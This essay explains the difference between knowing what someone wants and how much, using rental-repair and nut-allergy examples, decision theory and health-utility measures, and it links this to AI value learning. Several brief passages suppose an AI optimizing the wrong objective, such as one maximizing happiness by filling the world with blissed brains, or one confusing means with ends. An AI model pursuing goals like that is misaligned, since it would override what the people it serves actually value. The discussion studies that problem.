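# Knowing That Something Matters to Someone and Knowing How Much

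## What is the difference between knowing that something matters and knowing how much?

A person can know that someone else wants something, or wants to avoid it, and have little idea how strongly. Economists and philosophers discuss this strength in terms of strength of preference or utility. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, discuss it in terms of value trade-offs. It is common not to know how strongly someone wants something, and two invented cases illustrate this.

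A tenant has told her landlord about a leak under the kitchen sink. He knows she wants it repaired, but he doesn't know whether she would pay $20 or $2,000 to have a plumber come this week instead of next month.

A host cooks with walnuts, then remembers that a guest is allergic to them. He knows that eating the dish would be bad for her, but he does not know whether a mouthful would make her lips itch or cause anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can kill.

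### Direction, magnitude and trade-off rate

Both men know a *direction*, meaning whether a person counts a consequence as good or bad. Even this involves a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's evaluation of one thing relative to another. It also gives a definition of "good" from Brogan (1919), under which a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation. The tenant prefers a repaired sink to an unrepaired one, and the guest prefers a dinner without walnuts to one with them.

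Neither man knows the *magnitude* of the consequence, which is how much it matters to the person, measured by what she would give up to secure or avoid it. If the tenant would pay at most 400 dollars to have the plumber come four weeks sooner, then the magnitude of the earlier repair to her is 400 dollars.

A *trade-off rate* is the amount of one good that a person would accept in exchange for a given amount of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes it as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. The tenant's rate averages 100 dollars per week of waiting over the four weeks, but it may vary from week to week. She may hardly mind the first week, while the bucket under the pipe still catches the leak, and mind the fourth a great deal, so a rate is only safe to use near the amounts at which it was measured.

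### Order and distance

Suppose the landlord also learns that the tenant prefers a repair this week to one next month, and one next month to none at all. This is *ordinal* information, which only ranks outcomes. *Cardinal* information also includes the size of the differences between them. The made-up numbers below show how much those differences can vary under the same ranking.

| Outcome for the tenant | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
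| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired this week | 12 | 12 | 29 |
| Repaired next month | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Never repaired | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All three columns put the outcomes in the same order, so they give the same ordinal information, as would any other numbers that kept that order. But columns A and B describe two quite different tenants. On scale A, moving the repair from next month to this week is worth 8 points, twice the 4 points between a late repair and no repair, so this tenant is in a hurry. On scale B, the same step is worth only 1 point out of 12, so this tenant mainly cares that the repair gets done eventually. If every 100 dollars is worth 2 points to the tenant, the earlier repair is worth 400 dollars on scale A and 50 dollars on scale B. The landlord's question was about this step, and the ranking doesn't show how large it is.

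Columns A and C, however, describe the same tenant. Scale C doubles the numbers on scale A and adds 5. The gaps are now 16 and 8 instead of 8 and 4, so the first is still twice the second. The value of 100 dollars also doubles, to 4 points, so the earlier repair still comes out at 400 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares scales of this kind, called interval scales, to temperature. The step from 10°C to 15°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 25°C, but 40°C is not "twice as hot" as 20°C in any useful sense. Most attempts to measure preference aim at an interval scale. The classic method derives the numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. Ramsey pioneered it in the 1920s, and von Neumann and Morgenstern refined it in 1944.

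A leak that is never repaired scores 5 on scale C, but this does not mean that the tenant likes the leak. Zero on such a scale is as arbitrary as zero on a Celsius thermometer, so the sign of a number does not indicate direction. Direction has to be determined by comparing the repair with its absence, as in Brogan's definition.

### Magnitude is relative to an alternative

To say how much she cares about the leak, we have to compare fixing it with something else she could have instead, such as money, a free afternoon or a new cooker. Baron (2000) remarks in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that people readily declare health more important than money and give little thought to how much of either is at stake. Their claim is almost meaningless without those amounts, because almost anyone would accept a slight cold for a large enough sum, while almost no one would accept blindness for a small one.

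The same goes for numerical claims. Suppose the tenant says that speed is "twice as important" to her as cost. Whether that is plausible depends on the choice she faces. If the plumber can come on Tuesday or Thursday, at prices 500 dollars apart, speed should count for little. It should count for nearly everything if the choice is between Tuesday and next spring and the prices differ by only 20 dollars. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the principle from decision analysis that, other things equal, an attribute should get more weight when its outcomes cover a wider range. Keeney, in a passage that Baron quotes, called neglect of this principle "the most common critical mistake".

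Money is a convenient measure of how much something matters because people can exchange it for so many other things, but it has no special standing. A sum's value to someone is its opportunity cost, meaning whatever else she would have done with it. Baron applies this to a shopper who could save 5 dollars by driving for 20 minutes. The saving is worth the same whether it comes off the price of a calculator or a jacket, since the 5 dollars will buy the same things afterwards.

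So a magnitude can change while the person's feelings about the thing stay the same. If the tenant loses her job, she may be willing to pay 50 dollars for the earlier repair instead of 400. The damp cupboard annoys her as much as before, but she now has more urgent uses for each dollar. Measured in hours, the magnitude might rise, because she has her afternoons free and will gladly spend two of them waiting in for the plumber. Both figures are valid, but they are useful for different decisions. Her landlord needs the figure in dollars to decide whether to offer her a faster repair at a surcharge, and the figure in hours to decide whether to ask her to stay at home.

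### Ignorance of causes and ignorance of priorities

The landlord and the host are both missing a magnitude, but they are missing it for different reasons. A formula from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, helps to show why. He represents a value as an outcome paired with a number, and breaks the number into two parts: what the outcome is worth to the person for itself (its *intrinsic* value) and what it is worth for what it leads to (its *instrumental* value). The second part depends on the person's *world model*, meaning her beliefs about what causes what, and with what probability. Where an outcome *o* bears on a single further outcome *x*, his simple version of the instrumental part rearranges to a product:

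$$\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big] \times \big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the causal effect of *o* on the probability of *x*. The second reflects the person's priorities and measures how much better or worse her situation is, by her own standards, with *x* than without it.

Let *o* be eating the walnut dish and *x* anaphylaxis, and suppose that the guest puts anaphylaxis 10,000 points below a normal evening. If the dish raises the probability of anaphylaxis by 1 in 10,000, the risk counts for 1 point against eating. If it raises the probability by 1 in 10, the risk counts for 1,000 points. Her priorities are the same in both calculations. The host has little doubt about them, since almost everyone strongly wants to avoid anaphylaxis. Nearly all his uncertainty is about the change in probability, the first bracket, and a doctor who knew the guest's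 medical history could reduce it without learning anything about her tastes.

The landlord may know exactly that another month of dripping will leave the cupboard damp and the tenant emptying a bucket twice a day. He is mostly unsure how much she minds emptying it and what else she needs her money for this month. He can learn that only from what she says or does, not from a plumber.

Most uncertainty about how much something matters involves ignorance of both causes and priorities. The landlord may also not know a cause, if he has not heard that the tenant has a newborn and washes bottles at that sink. The host may also not know a priority, such as how much the guest would hate a public fuss about her food. It helps to know how much of the uncertainty comes from each, because that determines whom to ask.

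Causal facts can also be hard to obtain. *Prediction of severity of food allergy* (Wasserman, 2025) reports that almost every patient or parent, on hearing the diagnosis, asks how bad a reaction will be. Doctors can answer only in part. Skin-prick tests and blood tests for allergy antibodies correlate well with the likelihood of a reaction but poorly with its severity. A patient's history is a weak guide too. *Risk factors for severe reactions in food allergy* (Turner, Arasi and colleagues, 2022), a review of 88 studies, notes that most people who die of an allergic reaction to food had previously had only mild ones.

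A specialist can somewhat narrow the range of likely reactions to walnuts by finding out which walnut protein the patient reacts to. *A Review of Walnut Allergy* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these proteins, which is related to proteins in pollen, typically causes mild symptoms in the mouth. *Recent advances in diagnosing and managing nut allergies* (Borres, Sato and Ebisawa, 2022) describes studies in which high levels of antibody to the walnut's storage proteins were associated with more serious reactions. But *Prediction of food allergy reaction severity* (Fitzhugh, 2025) finds no single biomarker or patient characteristic that is enough to predict severity. So the guest may know little more than the host about how serious her reaction would be. Her ignorance is still causal, since it concerns what walnuts would do to her, and she could not remedy it by reflecting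 on what she wants.

The probabilities in de Font-Reaulx's formula are the person's own, so the result depends on her beliefs even when they are wrong. A guest who wrongly believes that walnuts can do no worse than make her lips itch would give up very little to avoid them, so by that measure they matter little to her. A better-informed host would still take the dish away. De Font-Reaulx raises the same difficulty with a smoker who believes that smoking has a negligible effect on his health, and leaves open whether one should serve what such a person wants or what he would want if he knew the facts. A claim about how much something matters to someone can therefore mean how much it matters given what she believes, or how much it would matter if she knew the facts, and these differ whenever she is badly misinformed.

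### One person's scale and another's

So far each case has involved one person's priorities. Now suppose the landlord has two requests and only one workman free this week. The tenant upstairs wants her leak repaired, and the tenant downstairs wants his broken intercom replaced. People tend to say that the landlord must find out "what matters most", a phrase that combines three different questions.

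We can ask three different questions about what matters to people. The first is how one person ranks two outcomes, such as whether the upstairs tenant would rather have her sink repaired or the hallway painted. The second is how far apart the two outcomes are for her. The third is whether the sink matters more to her than the intercom does to another tenant, which is an *interpersonal comparison*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* formally distinguishes comparisons of level (is this person at least as well off under *x* as under *y*?) from comparisons of unit (what is the ratio of this gain to that one?), and notes that either kind can be made within one person or between two. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose framework the field started from, accepted only comparisons of level within one person as meaningful, so his framework excluded statements about strength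 of preference and comparisons between different people's preferences.

Full cardinal information about both tenants would still not settle the landlord's problem. Suppose the repair this week is worth 8 points to her and the new intercom is worth 5 points to him, each on a scale fitted to that person's own choices. Multiplying all his numbers by ten would preserve the ratios between his gains and the choices we would predict for him, but his 5 would become 50 and exceed her 8, even though nothing about either tenant had changed. The landlord therefore cannot use these scales to compare one tenant's gain with the other's.

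Asking both tenants what they would pay for a repair gives two figures in dollars, but it doesn't settle which of them cares more. If he offers 900 dollars and she offers 400, he may just be richer. Each offer measures how much a tenant values a repair relative to what else that tenant could buy with the money. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether any further fact makes the two tenants' scales comparable.

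### Why the gap matters for AI

An AI system that acts for people faces the same problem whenever their aims conflict. Imagine one that handles repairs for the landlord. From old messages it has correctly learned that the upstairs tenant wants leaks repaired, dislikes extra charges and does not like strangers in the flat while she is out. Then a plumber offers to come tomorrow, for a surcharge of 150 dollars, at an hour when she will be at work. Accepting would satisfy one of her wishes and go against the other two, and the system can't decide whether to accept just from knowing what she likes and dislikes. It also can't count on having seen her face a similar choice before. De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour reveals, so a system must predict the rest from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem, and notes that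 it gets harder the more the system is able to affect. Software that only picks the next song has to be right about a person's taste in music, while a system with a budget and the authority to spend it has to weigh money, time, privacy and comfort against one another for people who may never have made those trade-offs themselves.

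## Can how much one thing matters be worked out from other things a person values?

De Font-Reaulx argues that how much one thing matters to a person can often be worked out from other things she values. People value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to. An observer who knows someone's basic values and her beliefs about causes can therefore calculate how much she values many other things, including things she has never thought about. But the calculation has to start from how much at least some things matter to her, and the observer must learn that in another way.

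### What a person never gets to show

De Font-Reaulx states the value generalization problem formally. Let *V* be the function that gives the value a person places on each outcome she cares about, and let *S* be the part of *V* that she communicates. An AI system that learns from her forms its own version, *V′*. Even if *V′* agrees with *V* on all of *S*, we can't infer from this whether they agree elsewhere. *V* includes outcomes she has never considered, because de Font-Reaulx defines a valuation as how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it.

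Several desires can explain the same action. In one example, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Bayesian theory-of-mind models deal with this by assigning probabilities to the combinations of belief and desire that could have produced the action. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it becomes more likely that he took the can by mistake. But an observer could correctly interpret everything Ben does and still know nothing about how much he values outcomes he never has a chance to act on.

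Data about other people fill part of this gap. Spotify, for example, compares a person's listening with that of other users to predict whether she will like a band she has never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this method can cover everything people care about. Many values depend on circumstances that few other people share, and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedent.

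### Are human values too complicated to predict?

Many AI safety researchers have expected generalization to be very hard because they accept a thesis called the complexity of value. In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in terms of algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. He claims that an AI built to do the right thing without consulting people any further would need preferences containing a large amount of data, and that any short instruction, such as "maximize happiness", would lead to unacceptable results. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

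Yudkowsky derives the thesis from three propositions. He calls them intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility:

- Human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- Attempts to reduce them to one principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure did.
- A specification that is nearly complete may still capture none of the value. With 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to describe a good life, an AI might have everything except the requirement that someone be conscious to experience it.

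Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Human brains evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit, but they picked up enough of this core that people could later work out how the planets move. He doesn't expect values to generalize this way, so an AI that handles three moral problems well may get an unfamiliar fourth one wrong.

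De Font-Reaulx says the claim of irreducible complexity is false, and his main evidence is how easily people predict one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health, and the harm a scorpion could do to them, rather than from how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

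His flu example shows that the inference works in both directions. If we know that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get a shot. If instead we see her getting a shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu.

Yudkowsky had accepted this kind of inference years earlier. His *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. She has a 0.9 chance of living if she gets penicillin and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. If her survival is worth 1 and her death 0, giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Someone who loved his sister just as much but believed penicillin caused pneumonia would want to withhold it.

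So the complexity thesis is about what a person values for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx cites Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) for the thesis, but that post criticizes people who think they have found one great moral principle from which all other values follow. De Font-Reaulx proposes no such principle. His paper mentions burgers, freedom of speech and the preservation of the tiger among the things people value, and he doesn't reduce them to anything simpler. His argument is compatible with a long list of basic values. It shows that an AI that had learned the list would not also need to learn each of the countless derived values separately, so it would still have much less to learn.

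How much can be worked out this way depends on how much of what people value is derived from their other values, and Yudkowsky warns that this is easy to overestimate. More freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful system that cared only about happiness would have no reason to give people freedom, because it could produce more of it by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If that prospect appals us, we presumably value freedom for its own sake too. Freedom is then a basic value with its own weight, and each such value gives an observer one more weight to find out.

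In an earlier version of the paper, which won a $5,000 prize in a 2023 contest on AI alignment, the author warned that his ideas relied on empirical claims that "could relatively easily be false", such as claims about how accurately people can predict each other's values. The scorpion case does little to settle how accurately people can predict how much something matters to someone else. Two people can both be sure that Macron's cousin wants the scorpion gone, while one thinks he would pay $50 for its removal and the other $5,000.

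John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who judged the contest, thought the submission's main lesson was about how to represent values. He thought a structure showing which values serve which others could be more useful than a flat list of preferences. Such a structure would resemble a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. He found the idea novel but said the submission did little to develop it technically.

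### The formula

The 2025 paper includes an appendix with a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The term *r(o)* is the intrinsic value of *o* to the person. The outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are those that *o* causally affects, according to her world model. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to her through each of them:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {} & \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] \\ & - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

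The sign ¬ means "not". Considering only *x*, the first bracket is the expected value if *o* happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. Because *x* either happens or doesn't, the two probabilities in each bracket add up to 1, so the expression simplifies to a change in probability multiplied by a difference in value.

To use invented numbers, suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent, and that having the flu is 500 points worse than not having it. The shot is then worth 0.06 × 500 = 30 points to her. If she is already immune, it changes nothing and is worth 0. De Font-Reaulx's formula counts only the difference the vaccine makes. He uses immunity to distinguish it from the Bellman equation, which researchers in reinforcement learning use to calculate the total value of being in a state. Under the Bellman equation, being vaccinated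 would have the same value whether or not Miriam was already immune, because only her chance of getting the flu afterwards matters.

He calls this version of Impact simplified and names two corrections. The first is to treat *o* as the result of an outside intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as *do(o)*. Suppose Miriam believes that doctors mainly vaccinate frail patients, who catch the flu more often. Vaccinated people might then have more flu than unvaccinated people in her world model, even though the vaccine protects everyone who gets it, and the uncorrected formula would give the shot a negative value. With *do(o)*, we imagine vaccinating Miriam without changing our estimate of how frail she is, and the value becomes positive.

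His second correction replaces "the probability of *x* given *o*" with the probability that *x* would occur if *o* were to occur, because a conditional probability does not imply a causal connection.

The formula needs another adjustment for chains of causes. Suppose that eating walnuts is certain to give the guest a reaction, that a reaction is certain to put her in hospital for a night, and that only the night in hospital matters in itself, at −10 points. Eating the walnuts should then also be worth −10. But under the formula, the reaction is worth −10 because it causes the hospital stay, and the absence of a reaction is worth +10 because it prevents the stay. The difference is 20, so eating the walnuts comes out at −20, and each further link would double the figure again. We can avoid this by giving the absence of each outcome a value of zero, so that each outcome's value already measures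 the difference from not having it. The doubling is easy to miss if we check only whether a value is positive or negative, since the sign is still right.

### Magnitudes have to start somewhere

Suppose the host knows that the guest has a 0.5 chance of a reaction if she eats the dish and no chance otherwise. If a reaction is worth −20 points to her, because it would only make her lips itch, the meal is worth 0.5 × −20 = −10, leaving out the pleasure of eating it. If a reaction is worth −50,000, because it might kill her, the meal is worth −25,000. In both cases the host correctly concludes that she would not want to eat the dish. But the second result is 2,500 times the first, and all of that difference comes from the value he assigned to the reaction.

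He can try to work out that value too. A reaction matters because of what it leads to, such as discomfort, a trip to hospital or death. To apply the formula again, he would need to know how likely each of these is and how bad each would be for her. However many steps he takes, he eventually comes to things that matter to her for themselves, and he needs to know their values before he can use the formula. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume describing such a chain. A man exercises to keep his health, and wants to keep it because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. This chain explains why the man exercises, but not whether he would give up ten minutes a day for it or two hours.

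Once we know one magnitude, we can use the formula to work out others. Suppose Miriam spends an hour getting a shot only because she believes it lowers her risk of flu by 4 percentage points. Avoiding the flu must then be worth at least 25 hours of her time, since 0.04 × 25 is 1. If she also believes that avoiding a crowded train would lower her risk by 2 points, we can infer that avoiding it is worth at least half an hour to her, even if we have never seen her choose between trains.

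To work out how much one thing matters to a person from her other values, we have to know which of her values depend on which, and people often can't tell us. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime. He may need a moment to realize that he wants less crime for the sake of something else, such as human lives. Yudkowsky doubts that people store the full history of how they came to value things, and compares trying to recover it to archaeology.

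De Font-Reaulx argues that common methods of inverse reinforcement learning make a related mistake. If such a system saw Miriam getting vaccinated, it might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it could learn that the shot is worth 30 points to her without learning why. If she then became immune in some other way, the shot would be worth nothing to her, but the system would still assign it 30 points. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple example in which a system that confuses means and ends even slightly does very badly by the person's real goals when it pursues the ones it has inferred. A system therefore needs to store the reasons for magnitudes as well as the magnitudes themselves. The structured representation that Wentworth had in mind has this advantage, because it would show which numbers need to change when someone's circumstances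 change.

### How errors multiply

Even with the right structure, small uncertainties can grow quickly. Suppose the host estimates that the guest has a 1 in 10 chance of reacting to the dish, that 1 in 10 reactions would be severe, and that a severe reaction would be worth −10,000 points to her. Multiplying these gives −100, if we ignore mild reactions. If each estimate could be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about −4 to −2,700, because three errors in the same direction multiply to a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

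The host is unlikely to be wrong by the maximum amount, in the same direction, every time. If the errors are unrelated and equally likely to go either way, some will cancel out. When each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3, the product of three estimates is typically off by a factor of about 6.7. With five estimates the typical error is a factor of about 12, although the worst case is 243. But errors often have a common cause. A nervous host may overestimate every risk, and then multiplying more estimates makes his answer steadily worse.

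The host can badly misjudge all three quantities and still see that the risk of a severe reaction counts against eating the dish, as long as he is right that such a reaction is bad and that the dish makes one more likely. That is why someone who is reliably right about what others want and don't want can still be very wrong about how much it matters to them.

### When consequences pull in opposite directions

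Most choices have both good and bad consequences, so whether a person would favor a choice overall can depend on how much each consequence matters to them. Suppose the tenant would gain 300 points from having the leak repaired, but the plumber would have to shut off her kitchen for two days. The landlord knows that she would dislike this, and his best guess is that she would lose between 50 and 500 points. The whole job could therefore be worth anywhere from +250 to −200 points to her. He is right that she wants the leak fixed and wants to keep using her kitchen, but he still can't tell whether she would want the job done.

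The same problem affects the flu example. De Font-Reaulx infers from Miriam's wish to avoid the flu that she will probably get vaccinated. His calculation assumes that being vaccinated has no intrinsic value and considers only its effect on her risk of flu. But getting a shot also takes time, and she may hate needles. Suppose the protection is worth 30 points to her. If these drawbacks subtract 10 points, she has reason to get the shot. If they subtract 40, she has reason not to, even though she wants to avoid the flu just as much. The formula can include the drawbacks, but someone still has to find out how much they matter to her.

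If all the terms in the formula have the same sign, we can predict the direction without knowing any magnitudes. For example, almost everything that a scorpion in the bedroom might lead to is bad for almost anyone. If some terms are positive and others negative, we need to know at least roughly how large they are. This is usually the case when people have a decision to make, since an option that is better in every way is easy to choose.

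Close decisions are especially hard, because subtracting one estimate from another makes the error larger relative to the result. Suppose the landlord learns that a repair would benefit the tenant by about 300 points and that the disruption would harm her by about 280, each accurate to within 10 percent. The benefit could be from 270 to 330 and the harm from 252 to 308, so the net value could be anywhere from −38 to +78. He knows both magnitudes quite well but still doesn't know whether she would want the repair. He does know that neither choice would be a disaster for her, which is often enough to act on.

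### What we can infer about catastrophes

The argument is much stronger for outcomes that would destroy most of what someone values. De Font-Reaulx points out that people can reliably predict that others would want to avoid kinds of catastrophe that have never happened, even though nobody has ever shown an attitude towards them. They can predict this because such a catastrophe would ruin so many things that people care about more fundamentally. He sees this as good news for AI safety. A very capable system could cause outcomes for which there are no data on human preferences, but if it understood how values depend on one another, it should easily infer the normal human attitude to a large-scale catastrophe.

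We can also put a lower bound on how much such an outcome matters. Suppose the tenant once turned down 5,000 dollars to move out before the end of her lease. A fire in the building would also force her out, but she would get no payment and would probably lose her belongings. Even if the landlord has never heard her mention fires, he can infer that avoiding one is worth at least 5,000 dollars to her. He doesn't need to know how much her photographs matter to her, or how frightened she would be, because either would only raise the figure.

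A bound like this is often enough for a decision. If faulty wiring creates a 1 in 100 chance of a fire this year, removing the risk is worth at least 50 dollars to her, so a 30-dollar repair is worthwhile to her. If the repair costs 200 dollars, the bound is not enough, because the repair is worthwhile only if a fire matters to her at least four times as much as the landlord has been able to show. Lower bounds also don't help him choose between two serious dangers when he can afford to prevent only one.

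The bound also depends on the outcome bringing nothing good enough to make up for the losses. This is a safe assumption about a fire, but less safe about an upheaval that destroys some things people value and creates others. In those cases the observer again has to weigh good consequences against bad ones.

Lower bounds partly answer the worry about complexity too. An observer with an incomplete list of human values can still recognize a terrible outcome if it destroys enough of what is on the list. He could reject a world of brains set to maximum happiness if he knew only that people also care about freedom, friendship and knowledge, and that together these matter a great deal to them. But he would miss the outcome in Yudkowsky's fragility example. If his list left out consciousness, a future that preserved everything on it would look fine to him, and he couldn't infer from those items that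 anything was missing.

### Moral choices that observation does not settle

So far we have assumed that the person's basic values apply clearly to the new situation. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that this assumption can fail. He compares extending values to new situations with extending an empirical theory. As scientists learned more about the world, they refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. They could drop any concept that no longer helped them, but an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering in the same way. If its picture of the world changes, someone has to redefine suffering so that the concept still applies.

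Armstrong thinks an AI with unlimited observation and computing power could solve the empirical problem, but that extending values is harder because it "involves moral choices that don't come free from mere observations". He made an earlier form of this argument in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. There he describes an increase in an AI's capabilities as a change, and presumably an improvement, in its world model. If the model changes but the AI's goals keep their original definitions, he expects the result to go "hideously wrong".

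Suppose, for instance, that engineers have made an imperfect digital copy of a human mind and want to delete it. The tenant strongly opposes killing people, but she could learn everything about how the copy works and still have to decide whether deleting it would be killing someone. Until she decides, an observer can't work out how much the deletion matters to her by tracing its consequences, because her values about death don't yet determine whether this is a death. The formula therefore lacks the *r(o)* it needs.

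One possible reply uses De Font-Reaulx's definition of a valuation, on which the value of an outcome to someone is how she would judge it if she encountered it. On this definition, there may be an answer to predict even before she has thought about the question. An AI that understood her well enough might foresee that she would come to regard the copy as a person. But her verdict might depend on whether she first heard about the copy from its family or from the engineers. In that case the definition would not give a single answer, and anyone predicting her verdict would have to decide which way of presenting the case to her was fair.

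The objection applies only where it is unclear what a person's concepts cover. It does not affect the allergy and repair cases, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy things people value under any reasonable reading of their concepts. One reader replied to Armstrong that language models learn their values from a vast amount of human writing, so those values should cover about as wide a range of situations as human values do. On this view, a model would become uncertain in situations that no human society has faced, where people would also have to stop and think. If that is right, models would handle these situations no worse than people do, but they would have no way to derive answers that people have not yet worked out.

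## What evidence reveals how much someone cares?

An observer can work out how much one thing matters to a person from her other values only if he already knows how much at least one of them matters to her. The usual evidence is what she chooses, but a single choice reveals very little about how much she cares. If a tenant chooses an earlier repair over 100 dollars off her rent, her landlord learns that she ranks the repair above the money. She would have made the same choice whether the repair was worth 101 dollars to her or 5,000.

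### Bracketing with prices

The landlord can learn more by seeing what she does at different prices. Creighton (2019), in *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, gives an example from the researcher Kaj Sotala. One driver will pay a toll of 5 dollars to save five minutes, but not a toll of 10 dollars, so the five minutes are worth between 5 and 10 dollars to him. Another driver takes the shortest route whatever the toll, so we know only that the time she saves is worth at least the highest toll she has paid.

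Each new price can narrow the range. If the landlord knows only that the earlier repair is worth between 0 and 1,600 dollars to the tenant, he can offer it at 800, then at 400 or 1,200 depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Five answers reduce it to 50 dollars. But one careless answer can ruin the result. Suppose the repair is worth 400 dollars to her and she says yes to 800 by mistake. She then correctly refuses every higher price, and the landlord ends up believing that the repair is worth between 800 and 850 dollars. It would be safer for him to treat each answer as evidence that may be wrong and recheck surprising ones.

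The range also depends on what the person believed. If the first driver thought the toll road would save him fifteen minutes, we can conclude from his paying 5 dollars only that he values a minute at 33 cents or more. The range also applies only to circumstances like those in which he chose. Sotala points out that someone who always takes the slow road to save money would not do so if he were having a heart attack and driving to an emergency room.

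### Measuring with gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures magnitudes by the risks a person will accept, so it doesn't need money. Suppose the guest has already eaten a mouthful of the walnut dish and is certain to have itchy lips for an hour. A pill would stop the itching, but it carries a small risk of causing a severe reaction. What is the largest risk she would accept? The method turns her answer into a scale:

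1. Give the best outcome (no reaction) and the worst (a severe reaction) any two numbers, as long as the best gets the higher one. We can use 1 and 0.
2. Offer her a choice between itchy lips for certain and a gamble, the pill, which leads to a severe reaction with probability *q* and to no reaction otherwise.
3. Vary *q* until she is indifferent between the two.
4. Give itchy lips the same value as the gamble has on average at that point.

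The last step amounts to the equation

$$u(\text{itch}) = (1-q)\,u(\text{none}) + q\,u(\text{severe})$$

which we can rearrange to

$$u(\text{none}) - u(\text{itch}) = q\,\big[u(\text{none}) - u(\text{severe})\big]$$

If the largest risk she would accept is 1 in 2,500, itchy lips get a value of 0.9996. Going from no reaction to itchy lips is then a loss of 0.0004, and going from no reaction to a severe one is a loss of 1, which is 2,500 times as large. This is an interval scale, so her answer determines the ratios between differences, but we choose the zero point and the size of the unit.

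This only works if she believes the stated probabilities. If we tell her that the risk is 1 in 2,500 but she thinks it is 1 in 10,000 for someone as healthy as she is, then by her own standards a severe reaction is 10,000 times as bad as the itch. The pill must also be her only way to relieve the itch. If she has an antihistamine in her bag, she will refuse the pill at almost any risk, and an observer who doesn't know about it will conclude that she hardly minds the itching.

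The method also assumes that her choices between gambles are consistent. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must not be circular. Her preference between two options must stay the same if we add an equal chance of some third outcome to both. And there must be some risk of a severe reaction small enough for her to accept. Some people refuse any risk of death to get rid of a minor complaint. The equation then gives *q* = 0, which implies that the complaint doesn't matter to them, even if they would pay 10 dollars to be rid of it.

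Even when her choices meet all these conditions, they may reflect how she feels about taking risks as well as how bad she finds each outcome. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, notes that economists have long recognized this problem. A second guest might find both reactions just as unpleasant as the first guest does, but hate gambling and so accept a risk of only 1 in 10,000. Judging by her choices, a severe reaction would be four times as bad for her, relative to the itch, as it is for the first guest. This figure is the right one for predicting which risks she will take, but it may be misleading for choices that involve no risk, such as how much she would pay to stop an itch she is certain to have.

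### How health researchers measure the value of a condition

Health researchers use the same method to measure how bad it is to live with an illness. They need these numbers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction of that. Researchers can then compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it.

Neurotorium's *Disability weights associated with stroke* describes two common techniques. In the *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living with a condition and taking a gamble that leads to either a full cure or death. The interviewer changes the odds until she is willing to gamble. If she switches at a 90 percent chance of a cure, her condition has a value of 0.9. In the *time trade-off*, she says how much of her remaining life she would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. If eight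 healthy years are as good to her as ten years with the condition, the condition has a value of 0.8.

The time trade-off involves no gambling, but the usual calculation assumes that every year counts equally. Suppose the last five of those ten years matter half as much to her as the first five. The two years she gives up are then worth about 13 percent of the total, not 20 percent, so the condition should have a value of about 0.87.

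If the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 came from the same patient, the first would imply that the condition takes away a tenth of the value of each year, and the second that it takes away a fifth. Curing it for ten years would then add one quality-adjusted life year by the first measure and two by the second. *Decision processes underlying health state valuation* (2023) notes that the methods often give inconsistent results for the same condition, and investigates whether people look for different information when a question is about risk than when it is about time.

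It is hard to say which result to trust. According to *Construction of SG utilities*, researchers have often considered the standard gamble the gold standard because it follows from expected utility theory and, unlike other methods, includes risk. But *Correcting biases in SG and TTO* argues that uncorrected standard gamble scores are too high, because they are higher than time trade-off scores, which are probably too high already.

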